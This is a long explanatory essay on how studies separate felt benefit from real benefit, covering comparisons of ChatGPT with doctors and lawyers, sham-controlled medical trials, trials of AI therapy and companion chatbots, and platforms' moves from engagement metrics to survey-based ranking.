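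Experts also respond to style. The clinicians in Ayers and colleagues' study preferred the longer and warmer answers without checking the facts, much as the lay readers did later. In Hannover, ChatGPT's answers were again more than twice as long as the doctors', but the evaluators preferred the shorter ones. The questions there came from professionals who needed a specific answer about a drug, and the evaluators' criteria for quality included leaving out irrelevant information. How a study defines a good answer can therefore determine which answers its evaluators prefer.

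### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

In a survey by Seabrooke and colleagues, 45% of people said they would be likely to use a chatbot for legal advice, and 58% said so for tenancy problems. Several members of that team then tested whether people would act on such advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people, using 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o answered each question, and so did one of three lawyers, whom the researchers had asked to be brief.

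In the first experiment, 100 people rated how confident they would be acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9. Half were told whether a lawyer or an AI had written it. The second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom were told who had written the advice.

| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
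| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', by about half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. When they knew the source, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, mainly because the lawyers' ratings were higher than when the source was hidden. Readers who saw the labels probably gave the lawyers credit for expertise they could not see in the text. That credit would often be deserved, so hiding the source removes useful information along with prejudice and doesn't necessarily improve lay judgements.

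The third experiment asked 110 people how likely it was that an AI or a lawyer had written each text. They averaged 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one text of each kind, they would rate the AI's text as the more likely to be AI-written about 59% of the time. They told the sources apart slightly better than Shekar and colleagues' participants, but far less well than the Hannover doctors.

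Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the advice for accuracy, so the ratings can't show that people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT. But the published examples show how an answer can be wrong without seeming wrong. In one, a person says the council has rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT accepted this and advised complying, citing planning legislation. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the site is specially protected, for example as a conservation area. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

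In another example, a man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what that law prohibits. The lawyer concluded that the ticket had probably been issued under a different statute, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and gave the maximum fine. Lawyers are trained to question how a client describes a problem, but lay readers have usually written the description themselves and so have no reason to doubt it.

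In a 2026 study, law professors who judged answers without knowing who wrote them chose the AI's over their peers' 75% of the time. Ignorance of the law therefore can't fully explain why lay people prefer ChatGPT. But a professor can prefer an answer without checking every citation in it, and answering a legal question is different from advising a client, whose account may be incomplete or mistaken.

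### When a correct answer doesn't help

All these studies had people judge finished texts. In real use, people have to describe their problem, make sense of the reply and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

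| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | No worse than people using the models |

An expert who graded the models' own answers would have concluded that the models were excellent at recognising the conditions. Yet people who used the models were worse at recognising the conditions than a control group who looked things up for themselves, and no better at deciding what to do. Expert ratings alone could not have shown this, because they don't compare people who used the models with people who didn't.

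GPT-4o identified a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Many participants had left out important details. One with a gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and a model suggested indigestion. At most 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so about half of the correct suggestions were not carried over. The models often listed several possibilities, and people without medical training had to choose among them.

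Participants were imagining an illness. Real users might do better than 34.5%, because someone in pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to ask another question. They might also do worse, because fear makes it harder to describe their symptoms clearly and nobody gives them a list of them. The study doesn't show how people would do without any help, since the control group could search the internet.

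Patients in Bai and colleagues' study may have given GPT-4 low marks on treatment decisions because even accurate replies did not tell them what to do. The oncologists were less likely to notice this because they could fill in the missing steps themselves. Experts are much better at judging whether a reply is true than whether a patient will understand it and act on it correctly.

### What newer models change

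The models in these medical studies date from 2020 to 2024, so GPT-3's error rate is a poor estimate of how often a current assistant is wrong. Some of the change was visible early. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study in which evaluators judged ChatGPT's answers to clinicians' medication questions to be at least as good as physicians' in 39 of 49 cases with version 3.5, and in 48 of 49 with version 4. The evaluators knew which answers were which, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but mistakes like calling insulin a painkiller have surely become rarer.

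Patients' preference for AI answers is easier to defend when the answers contain fewer errors, because patients who can't spot a bad answer come to less harm. But the remaining errors become harder for researchers to find. If one answer in 100 contains a serious error, a review of 70 answers, the number in the Hannover study, has about a 50% chance of including none. To tell a safe model from one that is occasionally dangerous, reviewers would need many more answers, or answers to questions chosen for their difficulty.

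Greater medical knowledge would also do little to reduce the losses that Bean and colleagues measured. The models already recognised 94.9% of the conditions when they had the full facts, so a perfect model would gain only about five points at that stage. Most of the loss came from what people left out and what they took from the reply. A newer model could help more by asking where the pain is and by ending with one clear recommendation instead of a list. Another randomised study with a control group is needed to test whether current models do this well enough to improve people's decisions, since neither users' ratings nor experts' grades can establish that.

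## How do blinded and sham-controlled trials separate felt benefit from real benefit?

The result of a randomised trial is a difference between groups, so its meaning depends on what the control group received. For example, the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested would probably have looked better against a control group that couldn't search the internet.

The choice matters most when the outcome is how people feel, because people usually know whether they got the treatment. Researchers deal with this by blinding participants, which means hiding from them which group they are in. A trial is double-blind if the staff who work with the participants don't know either.

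### What each control group removes

Suppose people with back pain try a new treatment in an open trial, where everyone knows what they are getting, and their pain falls by 30 points on a 100-point scale. The fall could have five parts:

improvement in an open trial = specific effect + expectation + attention + natural recovery + reporting

The specific effect is the change caused by the part of the treatment that is supposed to work. Expectation is the relief people feel because they believe they will get better, and attention is the effect of being listened to and examined. Natural recovery is the change that would have happened anyway. Reporting is the extra improvement people claim out of politeness or hope.

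In the invented example below, the specific effect is 5 points, expectation 6, attention 6, natural recovery 10 and reporting 3.

| Comparison group | Its own improvement | Apparent effect of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None (before and after only) | – | 30 |
| No treatment | 10 | 20 |
| Waiting list | 7 | 23 |
| Active control that people expect little from | 16 | 14 |
| Sham that people believe in | 25 | 5 |

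The same treatment's apparent benefit can range from 5 to 30 points, depending on the comparison group. The benefit looks larger against a waiting list than against no treatment because people who have been promised help may put off exercising or seeing another doctor, and so recover more slowly than they would have on their own.

An active control takes up similar time and attention to the treatment, so comparing the two removes more of the non-specific effects. But the comparison also removes any real benefit they share. If the control were a gentle exercise class that relieved back pain, a good treatment for back pain would look weak. A sham imitates the treatment without its supposedly active part, so comparing the treatment with a sham isolates its specific effect if people can't tell the difference.

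The parts may not add up this neatly in practice. For example, if expectation has already relieved all of someone's pain, a drug can't relieve any more.

### Four ways to treat asthma

In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (2011), Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues randomised 46 patients with mild to moderate asthma, of whom 39 finished. Over 12 visits, each patient received each of four options three times, in random order: an inhaler containing albuterol, which opens the airways; an identical inhaler without the drug; sham acupuncture; or nothing except the tests.

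At every visit the researchers measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, and repeated the test every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients also rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete) and said whether they thought the treatment was genuine. The researchers converted the improvement ratings to percentages.

| | Improvement in measured lung function | Improvement patients reported | Patients who believed the treatment was genuine |
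|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% | 73% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% | 66% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% | 85% |
| Nothing | 7.1% | 21% | – |

Subtracting one row from another separates the drug's effect from the inert inhaler's and from the change that occurred without treatment. Lung function improved by 7.1% when patients received nothing, perhaps because asthma varies over a few hours and people get better at the test. The inert inhaler added 0.4 points and the drug a further 12.6. Patients reported a 21% improvement when they received nothing. The inert inhaler added 24 points to this and the drug only five more, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). So the drug accounted for nearly two-thirds of the measured improvement and about a tenth of the reported improvement.

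A clinic that offered acupuncture and surveyed its patients would have concluded that the treatment worked about as well as the standard drug. The trial also needed a group that received nothing, because a placebo group alone could not have shown whether the 45% improvement that patients reported came from using an inhaler or from waiting two hours.

The study was a small pilot, and the researchers had devised the rating scale themselves. The scale gave patients no way to report that they felt worse, so ordinary ups and downs would have shown up as improvement, which may account for part of the 21%. Wechsler and colleagues suggest that people with asthma may be poor at sensing changes in their own airflow. They think politeness is an unlikely explanation, since patients who received nothing also reported some improvement. But politeness could still have played a part, because patients who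 were given a treatment had more reason to be polite.

### Knee surgery and heart stents

Surgeons once treated many arthritic knees by arthroscopy, inserting a thin instrument through small cuts to rinse the joint or smooth its surfaces. In earlier studies without a control group, about half of the patients said their pain had eased. In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, Moseley and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 180 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston to rinsing, rinsing and smoothing, or a sham operation. For the sham, the surgeon made the cuts and acted out the procedure without putting the instrument into the knee.

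Two years later, average knee pain on a 100-point scale was 53.7 after rinsing, 51.4 after smoothing and 51.6 after the sham. Patients who praised the operation in earlier studies may well have felt better, but apparently not because of the surgery inside the joint. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the sham relieved pain or whether patients' pain would have followed the same course without it. More than four in ten eligible patients declined to take part, and those who agreed may have differed from the rest.

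Heart stents were a harder case because the treatment has a visible effect. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery, and doctors often insert one to relieve angina, the chest pain that comes on with exertion. In the ORBITA trial, Al-Lamee, Thompson and colleagues (2018) spent six weeks improving the medication of 200 patients with one severely narrowed artery. They then randomly assigned the patients to a stent or a sham procedure, using sedation and headphones so that patients could not tell which they were getting.

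Six weeks later, treadmill exercise time had increased by 28.4 seconds in patients with a stent and by 11.8 seconds in those who had the sham. The difference of 16.6 seconds was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 8.9 seconds worse to 42 seconds better). In an open trial, the whole 28.4-second increase would have looked like an effect of the stent.

ORBITA-2 (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023) found that stents relieve angina more than a sham procedure does, confirming that patients were right to say stents helped them. The trial had 301 patients stop their angina drugs and record their angina every day on a phone app. After 12 weeks, the average score on a scale from 0 to 79, where higher is worse, was 2.9 with a stent and 5.6 with the sham. Patients with a stent could also exercise for about a minute longer. Many people had taken the earlier ORBITA trial as evidence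 that stents relieve angina only as a placebo, but its patients were already taking several angina drugs, which left the stent less to relieve.

ORBITA tested what a stent adds to good medication, and ORBITA-2 tested what it does without that medication, so the two trials don't conflict. A patient already on several drugs should therefore expect a different amount of relief from a stent than one who can't tolerate them.

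ORBITA-2 relied mainly on patients' reports of their own symptoms, which suits angina because nobody else can feel it. Blinding ensures that expectation and politeness affect both groups about equally, so the difference between their reports reflects the treatment. Researchers therefore don't have to distrust patients or replace their reports with a laboratory measure.

### When people think an AI is helping

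Software trials rarely include a sham, even though people often have strong expectations of software. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of expecting AI help when there was no AI. They told participants that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. The webcam recorded nothing, and the puzzles came in random order.

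In their second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it, and the researchers analysed data from 75 people. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, used a different task, identifying a letter that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. They claimed that an AI was adjusting the pace to each participant's stress. The table combines the two studies. Kloft and colleagues' estimates average what people said before and after the task.

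| | With the supposed AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles: expected correct, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Word puzzles: actually correct | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters: estimated correct, out of 200 | 142 | 130 |
| Letters: actually correct (approximate) | 180 | 179 |

In the word puzzles, people on average predicted their performance with the AI about correctly but underestimated how well they would do without it. After solving the puzzles, they rated their performance lower than they had predicted in both conditions, but still higher with the AI than without it. METR's programmers held a similar belief after finishing their tasks.

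Kloft and colleagues also told half of their participants that the AI system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Those participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, some participants had to correctly answer questions about the negative description before continuing. These participants no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, but they still thought it would make them faster.

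Belief in the AI may have improved performance slightly. In the letter task, people responded in 604 milliseconds with the supposed AI and 611 without it. Practice had a larger effect, cutting the average from 619 milliseconds in the first half to 596 in the second. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, though the speed advantage did not depend on how much they believed.

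These tasks were short and artificial, and participants had little way to check whether the system was working, whereas a programmer can see the code that an AI writes. But people told they had AI help expected an advantage of 10% to 16% in correct answers where almost none existed. A similar gain reported in a survey about a real AI tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool works.

### Personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies

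Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, used an active control to test whether advice from an AI improves people's lives. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

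By then 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. The chatbot gave advice about hobbies too, and some people may say yes to such a question whatever they did. Only the difference, 16 percentage points, can be attributed to discussing a personal problem. All these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked them.

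Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a well-being measure that combined ten questionnaires. At the follow-up, the estimated difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Giving the AI personal information about its users raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Users whose information the AI had were slightly better off than those who received advice without it, but no better off than the hobby group.

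In both the advice group and the hobby group, which received suggestions about pastimes, people who said they followed the suggestions reported more improvement than those who didn't. They also rated the suggestions' value about one point higher on a five-point scale. A company with only the advice group's data could have presented these differences as evidence that its advice worked. The most likely explanations are that motivated people both act on advice and improve, or that people who give one favourable answer tend to give another.

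Like Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, this one had no group that didn't talk to an AI. If a friendly chat about gardening improves well-being for three weeks, personal advice could do the same and the comparison would show no difference. Luettgau and colleagues found that well-being returned roughly to where it had started in both groups, which makes that unlikely, but they can't rule it out without a group that had no conversation. They also filtered out harmful advice and studied a single conversation among people who were mostly not in crisis.

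### AI companions and therapy apps

In trials of apps for loneliness and mental health, the results look better when the control is weaker. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Participants either used it for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, and Therabot users improved considerably more than people on the waiting list.

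The 51% is the total improvement, so it includes natural recovery, like the 30 points in the invented example. The comparison with the waiting list removes natural recovery but not the effects of expectation, attention and reporting. The volunteers were probably hopeful about AI therapy, and their symptom scores came from questionnaires. The gap between the groups was large enough that the therapy seems likely to have had some specific effect, but the trial can't show how much of the gap it caused.

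Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, also used a waiting list. They gave 486 American students either access to Flourish, a well-being app built around a chatbot, or nothing new for six weeks. Flourish users ended with more positive feelings than students on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also reported slightly more resilience and a stronger sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, and slightly faster among the app's users, so a before-and-after comparison of users alone would have overstated the app's effect by including the drop that came from students settling in.

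Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that without an active control they can't rule out effects of general engagement, or of participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They take some reassurance from the 58% of users who mentioned better well-being unprompted when asked what the app was like. But those comments came from the same unblinded users as the ratings, so the same expectations could have produced both. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

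In a University of British Columbia trial with an active control, Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: writing one sentence in a journal, texting a fellow student they didn't already know, or chatting with "Sam", an AI designed to be a caring friend. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam left students in a less negative mood than journaling did, but no less lonely.

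Including a human partner also made the chatbot's failure more informative. A trial may find no effect because the treatment is useless, or because the trial was too short or the questionnaire too crude to detect one. Here the same questionnaire detected a change in two weeks among students who texted a person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared a companion chatbot with word games but had no human-partner group. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among 183 people over 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), but it could have missed a small one.

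That trial also found that people who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had affected their relationships more. The word-game group showed no such pattern. Relying on users' own accounts could therefore mislead, because those who most wanted connection were the most likely to report an effect, even though on average chatbot users' relationships fared no better than those of people playing word games.

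The contrast between the student trials has more than one possible explanation. Flourish may have reduced loneliness only compared with receiving nothing, and might not have done better than keeping a journal. Flourish also prompts users to do things with other people, such as complimenting someone, whereas Sam did not. In the British Columbia trial, the pairs of students had met briefly in person before texting, which may have helped them trust each other, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about isolated older people.

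### The difficulty of making a sham chatbot

A placebo inhaler looks and feels like the real one, and a sham acupuncture needle can have a blunt tip that pricks without going in. But a chatbot's supposed active part is the conversation, which nobody can remove without the user noticing. Participants in the British Columbia trial knew whether they were talking to an AI, a person or nobody, so if they expected more from a person, that could explain part of the result.

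Researchers can vary one part of the experience at a time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared a full AI companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. It also told some people that the chatbot was human, which isolates the effect of that belief because the technology stays the same. Folk's *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human* varied whether people thought they were sharing good news with a chatbot or a person. Across four studies with 1,201 participants, people found a highly responsive chatbot more rewarding than a less responsive human. These designs show which parts of the experience matter, but a simplified chatbot is often noticeably worse to talk to, so users may lower their expectations as soon as it replies.

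Even in drug trials, participants guess which group they are in. Suppose people rate their improvement 10 points higher if they believe they got the real treatment, and 80% of the treated group believe this but only 50% of the sham group do. The treated group will score three points higher because of belief alone. Researchers therefore often ask participants which group they think they were in, but the answers are hard to interpret, since some people guess correctly because the treatment worked. Wechsler and colleagues' results suggest that modest differences in belief don't always matter. More patients believed the sham acupuncture was real than believed the placebo inhaler was (85% against 66%), yet they reported about the same relief from both.

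### When a placebo response is worth having

People may still gain something from a treatment that does no better than a sham. The asthma patients reported about twice as much relief from an inert inhaler as from no treatment, and *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a US government summary of the trial, lists both relieving distress and improving lung function among the goals of treatment. Wechsler and colleagues cite an analysis that found a similar split across many conditions. Placebos had significant effects on what patients reported, such as pain, but not on objective measures.

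For pain, what the patient reports is most of what matters, so a harmless placebo that eases pain is useful. In asthma, feeling better can be dangerous, because someone whose breathing feels easier but whose airways are still narrow may put off taking the drug that would open them.

The same reasoning applies to an AI companion that lifts someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely. Whether that person is better off depends largely on what the conversation replaces. Someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone has gained a little, while a student who would have texted a classmate may have lost more than they gained.

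## What happened when platforms tried to measure value instead of engagement?

Online platforms routinely run something close to blinded trials. They randomly show some users a new version of a page and others the old one, and few users know which they got. The company still has to choose which outcome decides the winner, and most platforms chose engagement, such as clicks, comments and watch time. Several later decided that engagement was a misleading measure and looked for one closer to real benefit.

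### How a ranking score works

A social media platform has far more posts to show than anyone will read, so it scores each one and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Models predict how likely the user is to take actions such as liking the post or commenting on it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds the results to get the post's score.

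*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this sum as the core of a typical ranking system, though a full system often has hundreds more terms. The paper came out of a one-day workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. It describes industry practice unusually directly, but some of it rests on what those staff reported without publishing data.

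The table shows how the sum works, with invented predictions and weights.

| | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Argument about politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 10 | 2% | 6% |
| Engagement score | | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of saying the post was worth their time | 2 | 60% | 30% |
| Score including the survey prediction | | 1.70 | 1.50 |

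If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would come first (0.24 against 0.16). Giving comments and reactions more weight puts the argument first, and adding a predicted survey answer puts the photo first again. But if the survey answer had a weight of 1 instead of 2, the argument would still come first. So a platform can truthfully say it uses surveys in its ranking even if they change very little.

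### A faulty search ranker that raised revenue

Companies also use measures of this kind to decide whether to keep a change after an experiment. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more adverts, which looked relevant by comparison.

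Bing's executives judged its progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so on those measures the bug was a triumph. Kohavi and colleagues showed what had gone wrong by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone makes 20 queries a month, two in each of ten sessions. Poor results raise the average to 2.2 per session, or 22 in total. If the frustrated user later cuts back to eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a short experiment will have ended by then.

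The researchers concluded that Bing should aim to increase sessions per user, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session are harder to interpret, because a fall can mean that people found the answer sooner or gave up. This choice fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves, in which opening an app is better evidence of value than staying on it. The metric also suits a search engine, because its users can switch to a rival far more easily than members of a social network can leave their friends.

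### YouTube's move from clicks to stars

YouTube went through a similar sequence, according to a 2021 post on its blog by one of the builders of its recommendation system. By 2011 the company had realised that a click didn't show that anyone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos with promising titles and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click still counted in the video's favour.

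In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time could include time poorly spent. The author admitted staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube then began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime".

Even that measure doesn't always decide the ranking. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube says it still doesn't want to recommend such videos. It uses trained evaluators for news and information, and medical doctors for health topics, and their judgements can override clicks, watch time and ratings.

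Most of this account comes from the company itself. The Mozilla Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that YouTube has continued to put engagement ahead of well-being despite saying it values satisfaction, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper on YouTube, which describes how its ranking combines predicted survey answers with other signals. Both descriptions can be accurate if the score includes satisfaction but gives engagement more weight. Outsiders would need to know the weights to check this.

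### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

Facebook (2018) announced in January that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're spending less time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg says that's great* (2018), and works out at about two minutes per daily user. The number of daily users rose slightly over the same months.

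Facebook made those changes in late 2017, then changed its ranking again in 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being. The company gave up some engagement in 2017, but the new ranking still relied on engagement, with more weight on comments and other signs of interaction.

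By 2017 Facebook had already begun to count an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" as worth five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook took an emoji as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression, because choosing one takes more effort than tapping "like". That is reasonable, but the impression may be negative.

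Publishers noticed the effects of the MSI change within months. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that in autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, and many comments attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed.

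A ranking that rewards comments can promote an insult as readily as a birthday greeting. Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that the ranking changes were making the News Feed "an angrier place", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021). News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices* quotes their finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The alliance represents publishers, who had lost traffic because of the changes. Facebook's spokesman denied that its ranking was to blame for the world's divisions.

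The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the weight must have promoted far more loved posts than hated ones. (Facebook later reduced the weight of "angry" to zero.) This is a fair objection to the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but it doesn't apply to the complaint about comments and reshares, which don't record whether the person was pleased.

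Facebook also ran experiments that kept the old ranking for some users. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal documents on the results:

- The new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.
- A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group who had gone without the changes for six months.

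If the survey split its respondents evenly between the two groups, it would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. The change therefore had at most a tiny average effect on people's well-being, which Facebook had used to justify it. But the experiments could have missed some harm, because users in both groups drew on the same supply of posts. If publishers wrote more divisive posts for everybody, as Peretti feared, comparing the groups would not show it.

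### Turning a few survey answers into a ranking

In 2019 Facebook began asking some users whether a post was "worth your time". Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, announced that the answers would affect the ranking of links, and later that year Facebook extended this to photos and videos. Other platforms do much the same, and five of the seven at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. The method has four steps:

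1. The platform asks a small random sample of users about particular posts.
2. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from facts about the user, the post and the engagement it received.
3. The model predicts what every user would say about every post that the platform might show them.
4. The prediction enters the ranking score with a weight.

Random sampling lets a platform survey users beyond the small share who leave most likes and comments. But it only controls whom the platform asks, and people who answer may differ from those who don't.

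The second step introduces more error. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, although some models did better. If both follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers only about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. That improvement is still useful to a platform that ranks billions of posts. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between topics, such as cat videos and politics, and between users.

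The model may also reintroduce engagement as a signal. Sethuraman and colleagues say that Facebook predicts whether a link is worthwhile partly from the engagement it has received. If angry comments coincided with favourable answers in the training data, the model would recommend posts that attract angry comments. YouTube checks its model by comparing its predictions with some survey answers it held back. This tests how well the model predicts what viewers say, not whether the videos did them any good.

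Workshop participants said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different answers. They also said it was hard to get people to choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale. This is why one YouTube survey offered four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative option, "not good".

Companies can also choose a question because of the answers they expect it to produce. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could use an innocuous question this way to justify demoting posts for a more controversial reason. Even if users answered honestly, the company would have picked the question to support a decision it had already made.

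Using predicted survey answers has improved feeds by some other measures. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, said that Facebook would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. The old ranking had counted angry reactions in a post's favour.

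Platforms could instead rely on settings that let users control their own feeds, but few people change them. According to a 2021 Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure clearly measures how many people are better off without like counts, because the default affected the choice so much.

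### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's engagement ranking from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

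Participants then read the tweets mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. They also described the emotions in the tweet and how it made them feel, and answered further questions if they considered it political.

| Tweets chosen by the algorithm, compared with the most recent | Difference in standard deviations |
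|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but among political tweets they had a modest preference for the most recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference led to opposite conclusions about political tweets.

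The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about 20. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It was also less hostile only because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common.

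So users may have got what they wanted while hearing less from people who disagree with them. This effect may depend on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced the tendency to show people posts from their own race or religion. The effect may also be avoidable, because when Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally liked tweets, hostile tweets became much rarer and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side.

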